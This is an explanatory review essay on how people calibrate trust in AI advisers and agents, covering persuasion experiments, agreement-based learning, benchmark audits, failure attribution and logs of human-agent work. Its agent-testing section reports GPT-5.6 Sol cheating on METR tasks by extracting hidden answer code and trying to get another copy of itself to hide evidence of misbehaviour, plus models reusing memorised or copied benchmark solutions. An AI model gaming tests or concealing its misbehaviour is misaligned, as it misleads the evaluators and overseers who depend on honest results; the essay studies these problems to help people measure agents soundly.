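The adviser's record made a large difference when students received feedback, but no detectable difference when they didn't. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded more of the confident students than the always-right one, 48% against 38%, but this could easily be chance. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for that gap runs from roughly 30 points in favour of the always-wrong adviser to 10 points in favour of the always-right one. The 46-point gap with feedback has an interval of about 29 to 63 points.

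These percentages measure reliance, and high reliance is not always a mistake. With a uniform prior, four successes in four attempts justify a forecast of 0.83 for success on the next. The students who had seen the adviser get everything right therefore had good reason to believe it the fifth time. The researchers had told it to argue for a false answer that time, and two thirds of these students gave up a correct answer.

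The 61% who followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times are harder to defend. Four failures out of four lower the same forecast to 0.17, and only about 40% of these students would have switched if they had chosen at random. A strong prior could excuse some of them. Someone who started with a mean of 0.9 and a strength of 20 would still forecast 0.75 after four failures, enough to justify following the adviser on a question they knew nothing about. But at the end of the experiment the students rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Some had apparently followed an adviser they did not trust, perhaps because its argument sounded better than any they could think of.

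Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, the adviser won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. This left little room for a good record to raise reliance, and the planned comparison found no reliable increase. A later analysis, which compared conversations in which the adviser was equally likely to be arguing for the truth, found that reliance rose from 74% to 90% after four correct answers. Feedback mainly lowered people's reliance on advisers that had made mistakes.

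### Hints and human advisers

Among students who got feedback, the one-line hints persuaded 25% when earlier hints had always been right and 6% when they had always been wrong. Conversations were much more persuasive overall, but on the main measure the adviser's record did not have a significantly larger effect in conversations than in hints. On a secondary measure, the change in confidence, the difference was just significant. Jones and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people learn whether the adviser's answers are a good guide, as they would with any other signal, and that the arguments add to the persuasion. If so, people who get no feedback would still be persuaded by the arguments but could not adjust their reliance to the adviser's record.

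The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers. The decision-makers were 263 American adults recruited online. All of them got feedback, and their adviser had been right either always or half the time. The model persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

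This does not mean that people ignore the records of human experts, because the human advisers were other participants, who had to defend whatever answer the researchers assigned to them. In 48% of cases, that answer differed from the one they had given themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One said, for example, that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Someone who hears a correct answer supported by false statements may reasonably attribute it to luck and give the adviser little credit.

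### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

A person who never learns the right answer can still compare a model's answer with her own. Lu and Yin tested whether people do this, using the speed-dating predictions described earlier. In their first experiment, 301 people made 20 predictions that most people feel confident about, and saw a model's prediction each time. The model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these predictions, depending on the group, but was right on 70% of them in every group. Participants then made ten predictions about harder cases, on which the model's answers were the same for everyone.

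People who had agreed with the model more often relied on it more in the hard cases. When people disagreed with the model, the groups with the highest and lowest past agreement differed by about half a standard deviation in how often they switched to its answer. Those who had agreed with it more also thought it was more accurate, although its accuracy had been the same for every group. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

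Agreement can be good evidence. Let a be the person's accuracy on yes-or-no questions and b the agent's. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) use this formula to show that the rate of agreement understates a good agent's accuracy unless the person judging it never makes a mistake. Agreement rates can still rank agents correctly. Suppose the manager and an agent each decide whether a contract renews automatically, and she is right 90% of the time. She will agree with an agent that is right 90% of the time on 82% of contracts, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 58%. About 20 contracts with each agent would give her a 95% chance of agreeing more often with the better one.

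If she is right only 60% of the time, she would agree with the two agents 58% and 52% of the time, and she would need about 370 contracts with each. If she is right 50% of the time, she would agree with both of them half the time and learn nothing. How useful agreement is therefore depends on how well she knows the subject, and people often consult an AI system because they don't know the subject well.

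Shared mistakes are worse, because they can make the less accurate of two agents look better. Suppose the manager gets 90 of 100 contracts right. One agent gets 80 right, and its 20 mistakes include all ten of hers. They agree on 90 contracts, the 80 that both got right and the ten that both got wrong. Another agent gets 90 right but makes its mistakes on different contracts from hers, so they agree on only 80. If she judged by agreement, she would choose the first agent and reject the one that could have corrected all her mistakes. More contracts of the same kind would not reveal the problem, however many she checked.

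The models in the speed-dating experiment had this property. In six of the 20 confident cases, most people were wrong. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The model that agreed least was right about those six cases and wrong about six others. It could have helped people more as a second opinion, but they relied on it less.

Giving participants a single accuracy figure changed this. In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 predictions that the model had got either 50% or 80% of them right. Participants then relied more on the model with the higher figure, and how often they had agreed with it earlier had no significant overall effect. If anything, people who had disagreed more often with the 80% model relied on it slightly more. That would make sense, because people can also use the figure to judge their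 own accuracy. If a person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, someone who agrees with an 80%-accurate model 80% of the time must always be right, while someone who agrees with it half the time is no more accurate than guessing.

Their last experiment, in which 402 people were shown no accuracy figure for the model, varied how confident people were when they agreed and disagreed with it. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed, but had no detectable effect if they had mostly agreed on cases they found difficult. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel out of their depth may not be alarmed by what looks to them like an obvious mistake. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the groups had not agreed with the model equally often, and to make them comparable the researchers excluded 94 people based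 on what had happened after random assignment.

### Learning about advisers from one's own confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people can learn about an adviser without feedback if they give more weight to agreement when they are more confident. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, and the software adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. After each answer, they heard from one of four virtual advisers and could change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One adviser in each pair was also well calibrated, meaning it was always right when it claimed to be sure. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

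Confidence helps because an adviser's agreement is more informative when the participant is likely to be right. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she feels sure, which is on half the trials, and 51% of the time otherwise. When she feels sure, she agrees with the better adviser on 74% of trials and with the worse one on 58%. When she doesn't, the two rates differ by less than half a percentage point. Each adviser appeared 100 times. If she counted agreement on all 100 trials, she would have about an 88% chance of ranking the two advisers correctly. Counting only the 50 on which she felt sure would raise that chance to about 96%.

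Participants overall rated the more accurate advisers and the better-calibrated ones higher, and the researchers found no sign that feedback changed this. The ratings of the 23 people without feedback, taken alone, showed the same pattern, but the result for accuracy fell short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07) and the result for calibration was borderline (p = 0.05). With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between learning with and without feedback.

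In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisers' opinions depend on the participant's own first answer. Without feedback, this distorted trust in the way the agreement formula predicts. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter on the same question, describes their main result as being that, without feedback, advisers who agreed with participants more often had more influence than equally accurate advisers who agreed less. The chapter partly replicates this result, but points out that people may simply prefer to be agreed with when it has no downside for them. When agreement is the only clue, an experiment can't easily show whether people prefer agreement or infer accuracy from it.

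*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), an older study, gave people richer evidence. As Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the dates of historical events, received an adviser's best guess and a range, and could learn how good the adviser was without being told the dates. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion and form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

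A date gives more information than a yes or a no. Suppose someone's guess at the date of the United States constitution is typically 30 years out. The guesses of an adviser who is typically 20 years out will differ from hers by about 36 years, while those of an adviser who is typically 150 years out will differ by about 153. A handful of guesses would usually distinguish the two advisers. A range is also useful, since an adviser who answers "between 1100 and 2020" is indicating that they know almost nothing about the date.

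### Why the chatbot experiments came out differently

The students in the chatbot experiments had neither of these advantages. Each question had only two answers, and the researchers deliberately made agreement useless for judging the adviser's accuracy. The adviser's record came from four questions that the student had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the two incorrect ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Both therefore agreed with the student half the time, and the student was equally confident in the answers each adviser agreed with.

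A student who used the method proposed by Pescetelli and Yeung would have given the two advisers the same score. The experiments therefore show what happens when the method can't distinguish between advisers, and they aren't evidence that it fails or that people don't use it.

Natural agreement would not have helped much with these questions anyway, because the researchers had picked ones that people find hard. Even when students were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong. A student who is right 55% of the time would agree with an always-right adviser 55% of the time and with an always-wrong one 45% of the time. Four conversations are far too few to detect that difference, whereas the dots experiment had 100 trials with each adviser.

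The remaining evidence was in the adviser's arguments, and students responded to it. In the third experiment, when a student without feedback disagreed with the adviser in one of the first four conversations, the adviser won 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was not. There was no such difference with hints. The students evidently noticed something wrong with many of the false arguments but did not carry that suspicion over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

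Participants judged the advisers slightly more accurately than their behaviour suggested. In the second experiment, students without feedback estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes (3.0 on a seven-point scale) than the half-right and always-wrong advisers (both 4.0), but they then followed all three at nearly the same rate. Measuring only reliance would have missed what the students had learned, while relying on their ratings alone would have overestimated how much this protected them from bad advice.

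The result probably applies best to someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The office manager is better placed when she knows some of the contracts well, because her confident answers are then usually right. As a small audit, she could give each new agent ten contracts that she has already read carefully, and check its work against known answers instead of relying on her feeling of confidence.

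Other features of the experiments may have made people easier to persuade. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and the adviser was trying to make false answers sound true. An AI system's unintended errors might come with different clues. The students were mostly women of about 21 at one American university, and they had five short conversations in one session. The fourth experiment included older adults but gave all of them feedback, so the failure to learn without it has been observed only in students.

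### Outcomes seen only after trusting

In those experiments, the researchers decided who saw the outcomes, but in ordinary life people's own decisions often determine which outcomes they see. In the hot stove effect, for example, people stop learning about an option once they avoid it. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested this with human strangers in 2010. Participants watched short videos of other people and decided whether to trust each of them in a game played for money. Some participants then learned how every stranger had behaved, some learned only how the strangers they had trusted behaved, and some learned nothing.

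Participants generally underestimated how fairly the strangers would treat them. Those who saw the outcome only after trusting someone remained more cynical than those who always saw it, because they could not learn that a person they had refused to trust would have treated them fairly.

Some of this could happen even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose 80% of strangers are trustworthy, and a participant starts with a forecast of 0.5 and a prior strength of 10. If she sees the outcomes for 50 strangers and 40 are trustworthy, her forecast rises to 0.75. If she trusts only ten of the 50 and eight of them behave well, it rises to 0.65. Both samples are 80% trustworthy, so she is more cynical in the second case only because she has seen fewer outcomes. She might also decide that the eight behaved well because she had chosen them carefully, and so learn nothing about the 40 she turned down.

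People may not respond to an AI agent in the same way. Each video showed a different stranger, so participants were learning about people in general, while the manager is learning about one agent that she may use hundreds of times. Strangers in the game could also choose to cheat. And participants expected too little of the strangers, whereas the students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation. Someone who begins by trusting an agent will use it and so have results to check, but she may never check them.

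### Feedback the next day

Delayed feedback has received less attention. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, followed 53 volunteers over five sessions, with two days between sessions, in a study led by the French defence company Thales. In each session, participants looked at 30 images and decided whether a soldier was present. After each answer, they saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. They rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 at the start of each session and after every ten images.

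The day after each session, all three groups received feedback that ranked each participant's own score against the best and worst participants. One group received only this ranking. Another also received their own score, the AI's score and the score for their final decisions. The third also saw six of the images again, with the correct answers and the AI's explanations.

The researchers then predicted the trust ratings from 12 pieces of information about the participant and what had happened so far. Their best model accounted for about 70% of the variation, with a typical error of about two thirds of a point. The participant's first trust rating was by far the most useful predictor. The model accounted for 52% of the variation without that rating, and 61% without data on which participant gave each rating.

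By contrast, removing the running totals that compared the AI's mistakes with the participant's, as shown in the feedback, slightly improved the predictions. This might mean that people's trust stayed close to where it began, whatever they learned the next day. But each of those totals was zero for everyone who had not received that kind of feedback, which made the totals hard for the model to use. The researchers had also dropped the ratings from the first session, when trust varied most and feedback might have had the largest effect.

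The model also used each participant's identity and first rating to predict that person's other ratings, so it might be less accurate for people on whom it has no earlier data. Like Guo and Yang's drone model, it predicts how much trust people report, rather than how much the record justifies.

The study had no group that received the same feedback immediately, so it can't show what the delay itself did. The speed-dating experiment with accuracy figures offers some indirect evidence that late feedback can work. Participants received no feedback during 20 predictions, then saw one overall figure and adjusted their reliance to it. But they saw it minutes later, just before the decisions it was meant to inform. A manager who hears about mistakes months later has to remember which agent did the work and how much she relied on it.

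### Which findings researchers have repeated

The effect of feedback is the best supported of these results. In the chatbot experiments, people relied more on an adviser with a better record whenever they learned the right answers. This held for students and older adults, for conversations and hints, and for two language models. The result also fits the experiments with full feedback, in which forecasts moved in the right direction.

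Studies by different research groups, using different tasks, support the idea that people use agreement as a substitute for feedback. They relied more on a model that agreed with them about speed dating and on virtual advisers that agreed with their judgments about dots. The thesis chapter adds a partial replication. It is still unclear how far people treat agreement as evidence of accuracy and how far they simply like being agreed with.

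In the second and third chatbot experiments, participants learned nothing from a record without feedback, but the same researchers ran both, using the same questions and students from the same university. The dots and history experiments appear to conflict with this result mostly because their design gave participants clues that the students lacked. A fair test would use the chatbot and its arguments but let agreement vary naturally, on questions where people's confident answers are usually right.

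Several other results each come from a single experiment. They include the findings that an overall accuracy figure overrides agreement, that confidence in agreement and disagreement interact, and that a good record has a weaker effect for human advisers. The Thales study is also the only one here in which feedback arrived a day late. It had no immediate-feedback group, so it can't show whether the delay made people's trust less accurate.

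## Test results and working records of AI agents

Many people in those experiments learned too little about their adviser to judge it. Developers who test AI agents on software tasks have plenty of feedback, because they can run hundreds of tasks, grade each one automatically and log every step. But much of that feedback is still ambiguous.

### Three scores from the same runs

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task would take a person, not by how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers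 couldn’t measure it*). METR fits a curve to the results that shows how success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores such runs.

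| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the estimate of a model's ability. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Suppose also that the odds of success fall by 40% each time the task length doubles. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is then about 9, 41 or 105 hours, respectively. The last two figures are far longer than any task in the test, so they depend on the assumed relationship between task length and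 success as well as on how the tester scores the four disputed runs.

None of the three rules measures ability alone. The usual rule, which counts a run in which the model cheated as a failure, may understate what the model can do, because it might have succeeded by working honestly. Counting the run as a success gives credit when the model has shown only that it can find a way to pass. METR found that discarding such runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Discarding them also makes the estimate too high if the model tends to cheat when honest work is going badly, because the remaining runs are the easier ones. The outcomes would then be missing not at random, as they are for a manager who never hears about certain kinds of failure.

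Someone deciding whether to delegate work should probably use the usual rule, since few clients would accept a result that the agent had copied from a hidden answer. But its estimate predicts performance only on work with similar opportunities to cheat. METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so an office with different instructions might see a different rate. All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating. If it missed some, those runs counted as honest successes under every rule, and even 11.3 hours could be too high.

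METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's capabilities from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. This is similar to relying on a prior when the new evidence is too ambiguous to change it much.

Less observed misbehaviour in a later model would also be ambiguous. METR says it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

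METR is independent of OpenAI, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

### Tests that reject correct work

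METR's difficulty was with passes that the model might not have earned, but automatic tests can also fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code. It passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests, most of which came with the original human repair. Three experts checked each problem before it entered the set.

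OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 49 problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

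The 59.4% rate of flawed problems applies only to the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not consistently solve, which concentrated those with unfair tests, because a capable model keeps failing them. The rate for all 500 problems would be 16% (82 problems) if the other 362 were all sound, and 89% if they were all flawed. The true rate is probably much nearer 16%, at least for tests that reject correct work, because o3 consistently passed the other 362. But an audit of failures can't show how many tests accept incorrect work, since those problems would look like successes.

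The audit also found that models solved some problems from memory. The problems and their solutions are public, and models learn from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the software's later release notes.

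Unfair tests lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems (80%), including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. It has then passed 369 of the other 418 (88%). But if it had memorised the answers to some of those 418, its ability on new problems could be well below 80%, so the overall score could be either too low or too high.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Reviewers examined only the flagged tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI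 concluded that about 30% of the test is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Here the selection works in the opposite direction. OpenAI divided the number of broken tasks by all 731, which treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If a tenth of those were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. A small random check would have limited this uncertainty. If reviewers had picked 60 unflagged tasks at random and found them all sound, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or about 22, were broken.

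Many passes on SWE-bench Pro must have come from tasks that reviewers later judged broken. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of them, even if it solved all 531 others. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum rises to 105. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI reviewers did so in 4.1%. Other passes may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

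OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in attributing their failures to the test. But outsiders can check the examples it published, and the finding that incomplete work can pass the tests doesn't make its models look better. Simply subtracting 30% from the number of failures would not correct the results, because a broken task can produce either a false failure or a false pass. The formula for correcting a grader's results requires a separate rate for each kind of error.

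### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Some AI systems combine several language models, for example one that plans, one that searches the web and one that writes code. When such a system gives a wrong answer, its log usually shows what each model wrote. This is more than the office manager has to go on when a payment goes out late, so it ought to be easier to tell which model was responsible.

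Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers and discussed those until they agreed. They then checked one another's remaining work. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

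When language models tried to do the same, the best results were average accuracies of 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, both with GPT-4o. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, but it found the right step only about 9% of the time, less than the 12% expected from guessing. The 14.2% came from reading one step at a time. Accuracy for the step fell almost to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

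Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent usually acts many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. Knowing the agent may be enough for someone who only wants to count each agent's failures, but a developer who wants to repair the system needs the step.

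Missing information explains part of the difficulty. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. It estimates that this makes at least 21% of the failures in those logs impossible to attribute reliably. For instance, if an agent uses the wrong date, it may have misread the document or received the wrong date from another agent.

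The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems, with each agent's instructions, inputs, outputs and tool use. Given the full logs, the standard method identified the agent responsible for the failure 66% of the time and the step responsible 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 17% when given only the outputs. Letting the method rerun parts of the task to test possible causes raised its accuracy on steps to 33% but hardly changed its accuracy on agents.

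Human experts didn't fully agree either. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. A program that scored 100% on such a benchmark would have matched the experts' final consensus, which may not be the true cause.

The two benchmarks also define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible, because correcting its mistake would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would hold the checker responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the mistake. A more detailed log wouldn't settle which agent is responsible, because the two definitions give different answers for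 the same log.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that a failure often has no single cause. They asked three experts to read the same 289 logs independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, while 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. An expert who thinks the system should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

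These percentages exaggerate the disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so one expert might include minor mistakes that the others didn't think worth marking. When Chen and colleagues asked for a single step, they found moderate to substantial agreement.

In and colleagues also tested language models, asking each one three times and ranking steps by how often it blamed them. The models' rankings matched the experts' much better than random rankings did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter logs from automatically built ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by accepting only one answer. That may be partly true, but earning partial credit for a ranking is easier than naming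 one step, so the new scores don't show that the models can find a decisive error.

Imperfect attribution can still help compare agents over many failures. In Who&When, all three methods correctly identified which agent in the hand-built system failed most often. But the failure counts for each agent are likely to be wrong. Suppose a browsing agent caused 70 of 100 failures and a planning agent caused 30, and a program identifies the right agent 66% of the time. It will attribute about 56 failures to the browsing agent and 44 to the planning agent. The ranking is right, but the difference shrinks from 40 failures to 12, just as a faulty grader narrows the gap between good and bad agents.

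A count of failures also doesn't measure how often an agent fails. The browsing agent may have caused more failures because it did more of the work. TraceElephant's 220 failures came from 380 runs, and the experts labelled only the failures. To estimate each agent's reliability, they would also have needed to examine the 160 successful runs, where one agent may have repaired another's mistake.

### Records of people and agents working together

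In ordinary use, a person often contributes to an agent's results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It reports that the agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, and that the company now has an "automated research intern". But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

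Suppose 80 of 100 such tasks succeeded, and people intervened in 44 of the 80, leaving 36 successes without help. If nobody had intervened, the agents might have succeeded in anywhere from 36 to 80 tasks, assuming that no intervention made things worse. An intervention may have rescued a failing experiment, or the researcher may only have changed her mind about the colour of a graph. The manager had the same difficulty, on a much smaller scale, in interpreting her colleague's two corrections.

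The range would be even wider if it included tasks with unknown outcomes. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those where the result was uncertain. If 30 such tasks were added to the 100 in the example, the agents' success rate without help could be anywhere from 28% to 85%. Researchers also chose which tasks to give to an agent, so these tasks may have been easier to automate than the rest of their work.

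OpenAI measured its own product, used by its own staff, and describes the measurements as preliminary. The figures support its claim about a research intern only as OpenAI defines the term: a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. They reflect the work of researchers and agents together, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed alone.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI tools. The company supplied the data to outside researchers but took no part in the analysis.

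The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before merging. The average rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using the tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at roughly 14 to 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

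By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. At first sight, the agents' work seemed about as good as the human work it replaced.

But code review changed over the same period. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half of pull requests received a human approval with no comment, which could mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or hardly looked at it.

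A steady rate of reversals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If 4% of changes are faulty and coworkers notice half of the faults, they reverse 2% of changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but coworkers notice only a quarter of the faults, they still reverse 2%. He et al. interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out less visible harm. There is some evidence that people still took care with AI's work. AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

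The number of bug fixes is also ambiguous. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The agents may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or developers may have been fixing new ones that the agents had introduced. The company's data don't show which bug each fix addressed.

Other companies may not have reduced human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Among changes without signs of AI use, people reviewed about 80% throughout the study. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific users may therefore account for most of the gap.

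Even a code review recorded as human may be partly the work of an AI system. In a survey of 2,590 developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI to help review code. Because AI models share mistakes, an AI-assisted review may not be independent evidence that AI-written code is sound.

He and colleagues couldn't compare AI models either. Anthropic released three new ones during the study, but the company's logs didn't record which model a developer was using. They tried to estimate each model's effect from its release date. As a check, they ran the same analysis with an invented release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether any particular model deserves more trust than another.

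### What a log must contain

A log can't remove every ambiguity, but these studies show which missing details make it hard to assign credit later.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted at each step, and what they had in front of them | Separating an agent's own mistake from one it received |
| Each correction, with the text before and after | Separating the agent's accuracy from the person's |
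| What someone checked, how, and why they chose it | Separating work that passed a check from work nobody read |
| The exact model version, with its instructions and tools | Giving each version its own record |

The manager's log might show that version 3 of the agent summarised a contract from a scan with page six missing. Her colleague picked the contract at random, compared only the dates and names with the original, and changed the payment date from 3 May to 5 March. From this entry, she can count one wrong date against version 3. She shouldn't blame the agent for leaving out a clause on page six, and she shouldn't count the termination clause as correct, because nobody checked it.

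She needs the same details for work that turned out well, or she will never learn how often her colleague rescued the agent.

Separate software should keep the log, since an agent's own account of its work is only as reliable as the agent. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR are a reason for this precaution. Chen and colleagues collected their logs with a program that ran between the agents and the language model and copied every message, without changing the agents.

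Recording the model version is necessary for comparing versions, but may not be enough. He and colleagues doubt that better logs would have solved their problem, because developers moved to each new model gradually while also using AI more heavily. To find out whether version 4 is better than version 3, the manager could run both for a few weeks and assign each new contract to one at random.
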